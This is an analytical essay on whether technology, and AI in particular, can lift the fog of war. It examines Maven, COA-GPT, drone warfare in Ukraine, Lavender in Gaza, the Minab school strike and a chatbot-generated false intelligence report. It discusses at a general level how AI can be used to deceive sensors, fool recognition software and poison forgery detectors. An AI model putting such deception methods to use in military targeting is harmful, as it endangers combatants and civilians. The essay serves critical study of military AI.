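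To show how small events can have large effects, Watts uses a 1991 computer model by researchers at RAND. Two armies wear each other down, and each calls for reinforcements when its losses or the ratio of forces reaches a set level. With 500 soldiers on the Blue side, Red can win with 884 soldiers and lose with 1,623, and the winner changes several times in between. A few more soldiers can change when one side calls for reinforcements, which changes the rest of the battle. When the researchers fixed the reinforcements in advance, these reversals generally disappeared. They warned against assuming that real battles work the same way, but Watts goes further than they did.

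He makes a good case that friction will never reach zero, but a weaker one that it has not declined. For the second claim, he compares the campaigns of 1940 and 1991, and argues that friction influenced air combat about as strongly in later wars as in the Second World War. Both are rough judgments, and he acknowledges that nobody has a general way to measure friction. He also acknowledges the complaint that the concept is imprecise because it covers almost everything that goes wrong in war. *Clausewitzian Friction and Twenty-First-Century War* (Gardner, 2024) makes the more modest claim that new technologies appear to reduce some kinds of friction and amplify others, and may add new ones. This fits the programmes since the 1950s better. Blue Force Tracker, for example, clearly reduced confusion about where American units were.

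### Is it enough to know more than the enemy?

Owens replied to his critics that a commander needs less fog than the opponent, not perfect knowledge. Watts largely agrees. He argues that the difference in friction between the two sides matters most in combat, and that trying to reduce one's own friction to nearly zero is a distraction.

The best evidence for this comes from air combat, where a pilot who sees the enemy first does not need to know everything about the battle. Watts cites reconstructions of 112 fights over Southeast Asia between December 1971 and January 1973 in which at least one aircraft went down. Of the crews shot down on both sides, 81 percent either did not know they were under attack or realised too late to defend themselves.

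Technology can create this advantage. After the Gulf War, the US Air Force tested F-15 fighters with a new data link that showed each pilot the known positions of friends and enemies and who was attacking whom. They flew against F-15s that lacked the link but were supported by radar aircraft, essentially the combination that had shot down 28 Iraqi fighters without loss in 1991. The pilots with the data link won by four to one or better. This is about the clearest success military information technology has had, though it came in a test.

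Knowing more than the opponent helps in a dogfight because both sides are looking for the same thing and the fight is over in minutes. It helps less against a surprise attack, because the attacker always knows better than the defender whether and when it will attack. Israel could probably see far more of Gaza than Hamas could see of Israel, but it still misjudged Hamas's decision to attack.

An opponent can also need less information. Hezbollah's rocket crews only had to fire at a town and leave before Israeli aircraft arrived, and did not have to find the aircraft. Comparing how much each side knows is misleading if one side's plan requires much more information than the other's.

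Sometimes the absolute amount of knowledge matters too. An American president facing a false missile warning would gain nothing from being better informed than the Soviet leader. Even a large advantage in knowledge may not get the winner everything it wants. In 1940, 338,000 Allied soldiers escaped the Germans through Dunkirk, and in 1991 much of the Republican Guard escaped the coalition.

### What would count against the pattern?

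Several results would count against the view that the fog of war is permanent, which is too easy to defend by treating every failure as proof and every success as a minor exception. One would be a system that kept finding targets for years against a capable enemy who understood it and was trying to defeat it. Another would be software whose forecasts of enemy decisions, recorded in advance, came true about as often as its stated probabilities implied across several wars. A third would be a lightly armoured force that relied on information and survived surprise attacks by a strong opponent as well as a heavy force does.

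RAID's results against live human opponents are a step towards the second of these. The data link, Blue Force Tracker and the detection of Soviet missile tests in 1980 also show that sensors and networks can work very well. But most of the clear successes were in locating or identifying objects, and several did not involve an enemy who was free to adapt. There is stronger evidence against being able to predict what people will decide or how they will respond to an attack.

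The historical record may make the technology look worse than it was. Baron and Hershey (1988) observe that "we do not usually set up commissions of inquiry" for decisions that turn out well. Israel investigated the 2006 war and the 2023 attack at length, but governments don't set up a commission when a sensor detects an infiltrator and a patrol arrests him. If a warning system works on 99 nights and fails on one, historians will mostly write about the failure. Inquiries can therefore show how a system failed without showing how often such systems fail.

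A history of attempts to remove the fog of war also leaves out equipment whose makers promised something modest and delivered it, such as ordinary radar. Because it covers the projects that promised the most, its high rate of disappointment is partly due to selection.

Some bias also runs in the other direction, though nobody can say which bias is larger. Armies and contractors advertise their successes and can keep their failures secret. The Pentagon, for example, kept Van Riper's account of Millennium Challenge secret for more than twenty years.

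The best protection against relying only on memorable cases is evidence that covers a whole set of cases, such as the hamlet records, NATO's count of its strikes in Kosovo and the 112 air battles. The hamlet records and the Kosovo count exposed serious failures, but the air battles showed how much it helps to see the enemy first.

Successful warnings are the hardest cases to count. If Israel had raised its alert level on the night of 6 October 2023, and Hamas had seen the extra troops and called off its attack, Israeli officers would probably have recorded a false alarm.

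## Is artificial intelligence different from the earlier attempts?

Artificial intelligence differs from the earlier systems mainly in how much material it can process. Software can now go through photographs, intercepted speech and written reports that analysts never had time for, combine them, and draft a plan from the result. The US Army says it can now do with a small staff what once took a very large one. There is much less evidence that AI can predict what an enemy will decide, and armies can also use it to deceive each other.

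### Material that nobody had time to examine

The computers at Nakhon Phanom could count how often a sensor went off, but they could not use a phone call or a prisoner's statement. Only people could do that, and there were never enough of them. Software can transcribe and translate radio traffic around the clock, so an agency like Israel's Unit 8200 would not have to leave Gaza unmonitored at night and at weekends.

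*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes how newer decision-support systems take in sensor readings, images, intelligence reports, military chat and social media posts, connect related items and keep the result up to date. Each user then gets the part that matters for their job. An air-defence officer might see approaching aircraft and the units that could intercept them, while a logistics officer sees which units will soon run out of ammunition. Colonel Arnel David, who directs NATO's Maven task force, told a conference that applying AI to only one system does not give a whole picture, according to AFCEA, a military communications association.

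Image-recognition software can be less accurate than a person on each picture and still find far more targets, because it can go through more pictures. The newsletter item *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets* reports that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time in older tests, against 84 percent for the Army's analysts. Suppose 100 tanks are spread evenly over 1,000 photographs, and the analysts have time for 100 photographs. They will see ten tanks and identify about eight. Software that goes through all 1,000 photographs will identify 60, and the analysts can spend their time checking what it flagged. The percentages do not show how many false alarms there were. The training pictures were mostly of deserts, and the success rate dropped elsewhere, so desert terrain helped the software as it had helped the bombers over Kuwait in 1991.

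Language models are also more general than the expert systems of the 1980s, because they will produce an answer for almost any situation, although the answer may be wrong. In a paper on international security, OpenAI expects general models that plan and anticipate events to matter more than narrow models that recognise images or guide weapons. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this view because it sells general models, but the view is reasonable, because military staffs spend much of their time on documents rather than pictures.

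### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The best-known result comes from the XVIII Airborne Corps, an American headquarters that sends troops to crises at short notice. Its first test of the Maven Smart System, Palantir's AI-enabled command and targeting platform, did not go especially well in August 2020. The corps then ran a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, in which soldiers and programmers worked together in 90-day cycles. When soldiers noticed that changing weather had made an algorithm less accurate, the programmers improved it.

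In these exercises, Maven used satellite and other sensor data and marked possible targets in the images. Soldiers decided which were valid and sent a request through the same software to the officers who had to approve a strike. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, reports that the corps matched the performance of the American cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and that it needed about 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 in the 2003 cell.

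The evidence for the comparison comes from interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and from one exercise that the researchers attended. Probasco left out details of how the Army uses Maven because the system is still in service, so outsiders cannot check how close the match was. The 2003 cell was also working in a war, while Scarlet Dragon ended with live fire at practice targets, which do not try to escape. Even a tenth of the reported labour saving would be large, but the saving does not show that the 20 people chose better targets than the 2,000 had.

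Probasco also writes that Army leaders hope to make 1,000 decisions an hour to strike or dismiss a target, a rate the corps had not reached. If a cell of 20 made all of those decisions, it would have 72 seconds of one person's time for each. If two people had to look at each target, they would have 36 seconds apiece.

Maven has spread quickly since then. It had 20,000 active users by 2025, and by early 2026 every American combatant command (a headquarters that runs operations in a region or field) had licences. The Pentagon's AI chief said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" data systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). In October the Marines opened it to all their commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* credits Maven with helping to strike more than 1,000 targets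 in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, ten times what was possible before. The promises have grown too, and officials said a new Maven reporting tool would give the Marines "information superiority", the term Cebrowski's school had used in the 1990s (Terrill, 2026, *Marines expand use of Maven with new AI operational reporting tool*).

NATO has its own version of Maven, which reached "full technical operational capability" on 22 June, according to a notice dated 12 August 2026 (NATO, 2026). It had met all the requirements of the alliance's operational command, was cleared for classified networks, and can run models from different companies, including Mistral and Meta. Rozouvan reports in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* that more than 50 applications built in 2025 were already in use. This technical milestone means that the software works and is secure, but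 no enemy had yet tried to defeat it. In the alliance's spring exercise, Maven had automated the responses of the opposing forces, which made the exercise a weak test of whether the system can cope with surprise. In March a NATO admiral told Janes, the defence publisher, "We are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us."

### Planning with a language model

The systems described so far mostly find things. In *COA-GPT* (COA stands for "course of action"), US Army researchers Goecks and Waytowich (2024) tested whether a language model could also write the plan. They gave GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 OpenAI model, extracts from military doctrine, a description of the mission and terrain, and a list of every unit on both sides with its coordinates. Within seconds the model produced a plan with an order for each friendly unit.

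The researchers ran the plans in a modified version of StarCraft II, a strategy game. The friendly side had 16 units, mostly tanks, and had to cross a river by several bridges and destroy 17 enemy units on the far side. It gained ten points for each of its units that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit it destroyed, and lost ten for each of its units that retreated over a bridge or was destroyed. Each version of the program wrote five plans, and the researchers ran each plan ten times.

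Without human help, the text-only version of the program beat the earlier AI methods on average, the best of which had needed 112,000 simulated battles of practice on this one map. A person then told some versions to attack the enemy's helicopters with their own and to send most of the force towards the enemy artillery in two groups. The best version's average score was 3.4 percent below a human expert's. But the program lost more of its own units than the expert or the other AI methods did, perhaps because it gave orders only at the start, while the others could redirect their units throughout the battle.

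This is an impressive result for a program that had only read the rules, and models have improved a lot since. But the test left out most of what makes planning hard. The program received the exact position of every enemy unit, so it faced no fog of war. The enemy did not plan. Its ground units drove to fixed positions and fired at whatever came within range, and its helicopter flew a fixed patrol. Some of the tactics came from the person giving the program instructions. Goecks and Waytowich acknowledge that the enemy was simplistic and want later simulations to include an enemy commander with intentions. A stronger model would probably score better in the same game, but that would not show how well it would do against an opponent who hides or changes plans.

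### Ukraine

Russia's full-scale war against Ukraine, which began in 2022, is the longest war so far in which drones have watched the battlefield almost continuously. Ukraine's Delta system, which Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list among the new decision-support systems, combines information from many sources to support targeting. But soldiers still do much of the watching themselves, on video, so the war is better evidence about cheap sensors than about AI.

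Columns of vehicles near the front became very hard to hide. In the summer of 2023, Ukrainian armour attacked through minefields in the south under observation by Russian drones, and the offensive stalled. That November Valerii Zaluzhnyi, then Ukraine's commander-in-chief, wrote that each side could see everything the other was doing. Both armies began attacking with a few soldiers at a time, on foot or on motorcycles, and by 2025 drones could hunt vehicles well over ten kilometres behind the front. This is roughly what Libicki predicted in 1996, when he argued that an army that must hide is bad at conquering territory. These changes are the best support the old American plan has had, although drones protected Russia's conquests in the south as well as Ukraine's defences.

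Even so, on 6 August 2024 Ukraine sent thousands of soldiers with armoured vehicles across the border into Russia's Kursk region, and within a week its commander claimed about 1,000 square kilometres. Many of the soldiers had learned of their mission only in the last few days. Ukraine also had an innocent reason to keep troops near the border, since it had to defend its own side. As they crossed, Ukrainian units jammed Russian drones. Andrei Gurulyov, a Russian member of parliament and former general, said afterwards that the military leadership had received a warning about a month earlier and had replied that nobody should panic. If so, the problem was similar to the one in Gaza, because commanders had the facts but did not believe what they implied. The surprise lasted only until Russia had brought in enough drones and troops. The Ukrainians were then as exposed there as elsewhere, and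 Russia retook nearly all the territory by the spring of 2025.

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked several Russian air bases with 117 small drones, by its own count. It had smuggled them into Russia in wooden cabins on lorries, and the cabin roofs opened by remote control close to the bases. One base was in Siberia, more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Libicki had predicted that enemies would keep weapons in vehicles that looked civilian until the moment of attack. AI might one day pick out a suspicious delivery, but it would have to find a few lorries among hundreds of thousands of ordinary ones.

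Ukraine said the raid had hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that about 20 were hit and ten destroyed. The gap resembles those in earlier wars, but this time satellite pictures of the wrecks let outsiders check the claim within days. A 2024 study of the war by Dominika Kunertova and Stephen Herzog, cited in *NATO and Emerging Technologies* (2026), concludes in its title that the new technologies "transform, but do not lift" the fog of war.

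### Does AI help the finder or the hider?

Christian Brose, head of strategy at Anduril, an American company that makes drones and sensors, predicted that hiding would become much harder, "if not impossible". Opinio Juris' *Symposium on International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2026) contrasts this view with the "fog of war machine", AI that produces deception, for example by imitating an officer's voice on the radio or writing convincing false messages. RAND's *Military Deception* (2019) had already argued that AI might serve to mislead opponents rather than to reveal the whole battlefield.

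The most developed version of the argument is a RAND report, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette and colleagues, 2026). One of the four competitions is between hiding and finding. Burdette and colleagues expect AI to improve both, and they recommend that the American military invest in deception. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won* explains how a fog-of-war machine might work. Software would direct swarms of physical and electronic decoys, generate false radio traffic, move troops during gaps in satellite coverage and sometimes show the enemy real units to add to the confusion. Deception often depended on talented amateurs in the past, but software could plan it continuously, as other software plans deliveries.

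The RAND team also argues mathematically that combining reports from many sensors is "NP-hard", meaning that no known method is guaranteed to find the best answer quickly as the problem grows. Suppose three sensors each report the same ten vehicles, without labels to show which report belongs to which vehicle. There are about 13 trillion ways to match the reports. One decoy that all three sensors pick up multiplies that number by 121. By adding a single decoy, the hider can therefore greatly increase the work for the finder's computer.

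This argument is weaker than it sounds, because it rules out a guarantee but not good results in practice. Planning delivery routes is also NP-hard, but companies do it every day with software that finds good routes without proving they are the best. A better objection to the finder is RAND's point that even a superintelligent AI cannot analyse information it does not have.

The side that is hiding faces uncertainty too. Anyone can look up the orbits of many satellites, but to fool an enemy's recognition software, an army has to guess how that software works, and it may not find out that it guessed wrong until it is attacked. *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) reports that Chinese soldiers are training to change how vehicles look to cameras, radar and heat sensors, to feed false data to an opponent's systems, and to notice when their own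 machines are wrong.

The RAND report is a preliminary analysis based on theory and history rather than measurement, and it cannot show which side will gain more. As in earlier wars, much will depend on whether the hiding army only has to survive or also has to advance.

### Which kinds of uncertainty does AI reduce?

AI has improved most on earlier attempts where the uncertainty is about facts that sensors can record. It lets a small staff examine far more of what the sensors collect, and Maven and Ukraine are good evidence that this works for vehicles. AI could also reduce an army's uncertainty about its own forces. Planning a day of American air strikes takes 72 hours, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think AI could greatly shorten this and help keep artillery supplied with ammunition. They found that the main obstacle was access to data rather than the software, because much of the data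 sits in slides and spreadsheets that individual units keep for themselves. Nobody has built the two systems they propose. The RAND team expects the same obstacle to persist in battle, because headquarters and units at the front each know things the other does not. It therefore thinks armies will still need to let local commanders decide how to carry out their orders.

AI can help check whether an observation is right when the problem is accidental error or clutter, but the gain may disappear when an enemy is manufacturing the evidence. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) describes a scenario in which hackers slip AI-made satellite pictures into an opponent's archive, and the opponent then underestimates the force it will meet. Software that detects fakes needs genuine examples for comparison, and War on the Rocks points out that an army could spoil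 those examples by adding the telltale marks of a forgery to its real radio traffic. The Atlantic Council sees more room for human error in military AI but no new kind of vulnerability, while an article in Foreign Policy (2026) warns that language models fail in novel ways and are open to manipulation. Hezbollah used false agents and decoy bunkers for much the same purpose in 2006, but forgeries are now cheaper to make, and an army could produce many that agree with each other.

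There is little evidence that AI can predict an enemy's choices. *Predicting Enemy's Actions Improves Commander Decision-Making* reports that RAID, the DARPA software that estimated opponents' plans, recognised four of the nine feints its human opponents attempted, while a human staff recognised three. The difference is too small to mean much, and the test had no hidden forces. In the COA-GPT test, the enemy made no choices. Today's models might do much better, but neither test can show that.

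AI could still help with this kind of uncertainty indirectly. In 2023 nobody in Israel systematically compared Hamas's drills with the captured invasion plan. A language model could have done so cheaply every night and flagged each new step of the plan that appeared in the drills. This would have made the "imaginary" scenario harder to dismiss, though it would not have revealed Hamas's decision. Officers who had already rejected a sergeant's warning might also have rejected one from software, and a system trained on their past assessments might have reproduced their assumptions.

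AI does not change the earlier result about a commander's own aims, as COA-GPT's scoring shows. Suppose one plan destroys 12 enemy units and loses 6, another destroys 10 and loses 4, and the same number of units cross the bridges in both. If a plan gains 10 points for each enemy unit destroyed and loses 10 for each friendly unit lost, the two score the same. If it loses 20 points for each friendly unit instead, the second plan scores 20 points higher. The program can compare thousands of plans this way, but only after someone has decided what a lost unit is worth. A language model could suggest a number, perhaps a sensible one, but the soldiers in the unit would have good reason to ask who had agreed to it.

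## What has AI done in the wars in Gaza and Iran?

In Gaza and Iran, AI helped armies choose and strike targets much faster than people could have alone. Israeli intelligence officers have said that software marked tens of thousands of Palestinians as suspected militants and that people barely checked the results. The United States hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day of its war with Iran, including a primary school that US records still listed as a military site. That spring, a chatbot's mistake about a ship's cargo almost led American forces to board a Chinese vessel. Software reportedly produced the errors in Gaza and about the ship, but at the school it passed on an error that people had made years earlier.

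### Gospel and Lavender

The Israeli army has publicly described one of the two systems it is said to have used in Gaza. Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, recommends buildings and other structures to attack. In November 2023 the army wrote on its website that the system helped it produce targets quickly. Aviv Kochavi, its chief of staff until that January, had told an Israeli newspaper that the army once found about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the new machine produced 100 a day, half of which the army attacked. These official boasts are good evidence of the system's speed but not of its accuracy.

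The other system, Lavender, marks people as suspected fighters. Most of what is known about its use in the war comes from six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, whom the journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed for an April 2024 article in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call. They said the software learned the habits of known fighters, such as changing phones often, and gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a fighter. In the first weeks of the war it marked as many as 37,000 people.

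About two weeks into the war, according to these officers, staff checked several hundred of the names by hand and found that about 90 percent were right. Commanders then allowed officers to use the lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm the target was a man, because Hamas's military wing was not thought to include women. The officers often served as a "rubber stamp", a phrase that *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) repeats from the +972 article.

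If one name in ten was wrong, the list contained about 3,700 mistakes, though the army did not attack everyone on it. The true error rate may have been different. One officer said the numbers kept changing as the army moved its threshold for counting someone as a Hamas operative. If the army lowered the threshold after checking the sample, it added the names the software was least sure of, and the 90 percent accuracy figure would no longer apply.

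Checking that the target was a man would also have missed most of the errors the officers described. The software confused fighters with police officers, civil defence workers, relatives, people with the same name and people who had been given a fighter's old phone, and most of these would have been men. At 20 seconds each, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about five working weeks. At ten minutes each, about 31 officers could do it in the same time. The army had called up hundreds of thousands of reservists and could have spared that many officers, so it chose to keep the reviews short.

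The army disputes much of this. In April 2024 it told the press that it did not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It called the system a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. But in a 2023 talk, the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200 described using machine learning in the 2021 war to find new Hamas targets from a list of known ones. He said his team ranked the results and chose a cut-off, and people made the final decisions. The talk makes the army's blanket denial hard to believe, but it does not confirm the 37,000 names, the error rate or the 20 seconds, which still rest on the anonymous officers' accounts.

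If the officers are right, only some of the errors came from the software. One officer said that the training data wrongly counted civil defence workers as Hamas operatives. People decided how long to spend on each name. The officers said people also decided that killing 15 or 20 civilians was acceptable in an attack on one junior militant. A perfectly accurate Lavender would not have changed that judgment about what a life is worth.

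Armies have counted civilians as fighters without any software, as American units did in Vietnam. No one has published an error rate for Israeli analysts working by hand, so the software may have been no worse than they were on each name. One of the officers said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. But without AI, the army could not have extended its practice of bombing senior commanders' homes to junior fighters so quickly. Before the war, analysts investigated a small number of these commanders one at a time before the army bombed their homes, and they could hardly have drawn up a list of 37,000 people in weeks.

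### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The first attacks killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, a Newsweek article (O'Connor, 2026), reports that 13,000 targets were struck in the first month. Maven, the American targeting platform, supported nearly all the American strikes, according to a Reuters report cited in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026).

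The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes Maven's role in the war, relying on a talk by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief. Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone pictures, intercepted communications and other sources into a common operating picture. It then identified which American unit was best placed to hit each target and drafted the attack, including the direction of approach and the munitions. Planning a strike used to take hours or days, but officers could now do it by clicking and dragging in one program.

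A thousand targets in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds, but many teams worked at once and much of the list was old, so nobody had to find and approve a new target in that time. According to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, maintains a list of Iranian targets that the military has built up over decades. Most AI targeting tools are designed instead to find things that move or that nobody has identified yet.

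Maven included Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, and accounts of what Claude did are harder to reconcile. The Decoder reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. According to The New York Times (2026), it does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest, and Albergotti's sources say it scans and summarises documents. These accounts could all be partly true if Claude helped choose which sites on the existing list to hit first. CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military* notes that the Pentagon has not said exactly how it used the model.

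### The school at Minab

One of the first day's targets was the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the military force that answers to the supreme leader, and had once been inside the base. Amnesty International concluded from satellite pictures that the wall between them went up between 2013 and 2016 (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*).

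The most detailed account of what went wrong is a Bloomberg investigation from September 2026, based on accounts from officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises the investigation. The school's separate walls and entrances seem to have been finished by 2017, and a 2018 picture shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school also had its own website and appeared on Google Maps, but American databases still listed the whole compound as a military site.

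In 2019 one American analyst recorded the changes in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, and the people who planned the strike never saw the note.

The site should have gone through several more checks. Military lawyers review the target list, and staff recheck each target in the last day or two before a strike. If they notice anything odd, they can ask for a software comparison of old and new satellite pictures, pixel by pixel. Albergotti's sources did not know whether anyone asked for this at Minab. A reviewer who had only a current picture and a record listing the site as a "naval base" would have little reason to ask.

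Staff then entered the site into Maven with other candidates, and Maven listed it as a recommended target for the first day. Officials told Bloomberg that some people at Central Command had expected Maven to flag old records or contradictions, though it is not clear why. According to Kalinin (2026) in the Ukrainian magazine Focus, one official involved in the review said they had been confident in their intelligence and had learned from Minab never to be too confident.

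The Pentagon's teams for reducing civilian harm, whose job was to prevent such mistakes, had shrunk by about 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team from ten people to one. None of them looked at the site before two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit it.

CNN's sources describe a somewhat different failure. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), they said that senior officers had ignored repeated warnings to re-check old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency", although the Pentagon's target-development platform displayed such alerts. In Bloomberg's account, by contrast, staff relied on the software for a warning that it did not give. Both accounts could be true if the alerts were in a different program from Maven, or if the people who saw them were not the people who trusted Maven. Only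 the Pentagon's findings could settle this.

### Who counted the dead

Death counts differ, partly because they come from different sources and dates. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) gives the Iranian government's figure, which is the highest.

| Who supplies the count | Reported by | Killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|---|
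| UN and Iranian officials | Livingstone, March | At least 168 | More than 100 under 12 |
| Iranian officials | Stewart and Ali, July | More than 175 | Not given separately |
| Bloomberg | Torpey, September | More than 150 | At least 123 |
| Newsweek, without naming its source | O'Connor, November | 156 | 120 |

On 26 November, nearly nine months after the strike, O'Connor reported that the Pentagon had still not released its findings. Some American personnel had known within hours that the United States had hit the school. President Donald Trump said in March that Iran had done it, and in June he said, "I don't think it was us." But neither Iran nor Israel has Tomahawks, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) pointed out.

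United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds in September to believe the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. They said its failure to verify the target "went beyond mere negligence". The United States says it does not target civilians. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, told Congress in May that the investigation was complex because the school was on an active cruise missile base.

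### Was Maven to blame?

Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the data its customer supplies or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that no evidence shows its software caused the strike, Torpey reports. Two people who know the company's contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data. As far as anyone has shown, Maven processed the record it received as designed.

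Albergotti goes further and argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because a program that compared old and new pictures, or simply searched the internet, could have found the school. This is plausible, and people familiar with Palantir's later changes say a new check for inconsistencies has already caught some. But Central Command either did not have such a system or did not use it on this target. Albergotti's sources also spoke in March, six months before Bloomberg reported what officials on the Pentagon review had found.

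The error was an old record that people had failed to correct. Maven made the last stage so quick that people had little time to notice the error, and it seemed capable enough that some staff thought it was checking the records. Suppose that careful reviewers catch 80 of 100 out-of-date records, and software catches 16 of the remaining 20, so that four get through. If the reviewers skip their check because they trust the software, and the software has no such check, all 100 get through. Adding a machine can therefore make a process less safe even if the machine makes no errors of its own.

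Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, told Newsweek that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He said AI that only copies existing military tasks "can speed up that type of error".

The same mistake happened without AI in May 1999, when an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during the Kosovo war and killed three people. The CIA had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency nearby. Its maps showed the embassy at its old address, nobody had updated the databases of places to avoid, and an officer who doubted the target did not manage to stop the strike. The close resemblance to Minab supports Lawfare's view that the main problem is how the Pentagon selects targets.

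However, the embassy strike was the only one of roughly 900 in that war that the CIA had proposed, while the school was one of a thousand targets in a day. At that pace, the military can attack more targets with outdated records before anyone learns from the first mistake. The Pentagon still had time to check its targets. If comparing a target's record with current pictures and a web search took half an hour, 13 people could have covered the first day's 1,000 targets in about a week. The civilian-harm teams still had more people than that, and they could have done the work before the war because the list had existed for years. Covering all 13,500 strikes would have taken 13 people about three months, but they could have continued after the war began.

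### The report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war, an American intelligence report warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN revealed in September that the report was false. *AI-generated report nearly sparked US military action against China* (Menon, 2026) summarises how it was produced. An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot to examine intelligence about the ship's manifest from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly concluded that the cargo was nuclear. The analyst then used AI again to turn this conclusion into a standard intelligence report, which went out across the military.

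Two of CNN's four sources said that armed Americans were preparing to board the ship, and two said that military aircraft were already in the air. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes CNN's account that officials looked more closely at the report just before the operation and found that a chatbot had helped write it and had misidentified the cargo. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it had "almost started a war".

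That last remark is one anonymous person's opinion, and China might have answered a boarding with a protest instead of force. CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying or whether it was a threat. Nobody has said publicly which chatbot the analyst used, whether it was commercial or built for the government, or what made the officials look again.

Here the AI made the first error. The intercepts and the manifest may have been accurate, and no one has suggested that China planted anything in them. The analyst then seems not to have checked the AI's conclusion against the sources, and the people who received the report prepared an operation before checking it themselves. They had time to check, because a cargo ship takes days to cross the region, while the officers who checked the false missile warnings of 1979 and 1980 had minutes.

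Using AI to write the report may have done as much harm as the first mistake. An intelligence report in the standard format looks as if an analyst has weighed the sources. Doubts tend to get lost on the way up the chain of command, and here there may have been none to pass on, because the person signing the report had not done the reasoning.

Keating considers the case a textbook example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford University, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told him that there had always been bad intelligence officers who never asked where their data came from. But "with AI, it's so much easier to be confident in the assessment", she said, and harder to see the data's source.

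Such a mistake is possible without a chatbot. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American warships and aircraft followed it for weeks, until an inspection in a Saudi port found none. The government had been sure of its intelligence then too. But that claim came from an intelligence service that had presumably discussed it, whereas in 2026 one analyst with a chatbot could produce a report that set aircraft in motion. An organisation that gives such tools to all its staff should expect more reports like the 2026 one, and needs checks that can handle the increase.

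### What did the bombing of Iran achieve?

After a strike, the American military normally assesses the damage in three stages. The first two cover basic questions, such as whether the weapon hit the right place. In the third, analysts review all the available intelligence to work out what happened and how the strike affected the wider campaign. Commanders had not ordered the third stage for the Minab school strike by early July, according to CNN reporting in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Central Command also restricted access to interviews with the people involved, which could have helped officers who were still planning strikes.

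One source told CNN that the review could not run alongside the independent investigation. Another said that the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of what happened after the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Trump had declared the sites "obliterated", but an early assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) suggested that the bombing had delayed the nuclear programme by only a few months, though the CIA's director said that rebuilding the main sites would take years. The assessment leaked, and the DIA's head, General Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his job.

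Analysts who saw this happen have a reason not to report failed strikes. In Laos, the Air Force claimed to have destroyed more trucks than its own evidence supported, but rival agencies could discount the claims. Lewis's warning also applies here, because a military that does not examine the results cannot tell whether its AI tools are making things better or worse.

Iran had also prepared for an enemy with good surveillance by putting missiles in tunnels under mountains years earlier. It had shown some of the tunnels on television. In the June 2025 war, the Israeli military said it had destroyed about half of Iran's launchers, yet on the last morning an Iranian missile killed four people in the Israeli city of Beersheba. A launcher in a tunnel is hard to find until it comes out, and using software to analyse more pictures of the mountain will not reveal it sooner.

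In 2026 Iran also found a way to fight that required much less intelligence than its enemies had. In late November it was still striking American forces in the region and attacking the few oil tankers that tried to pass through the Strait of Hormuz, which was effectively blockaded. An attacker can stop shipping without winning a battle if it makes owners and insurers afraid, and a handful of surviving weapons may be enough to do that.

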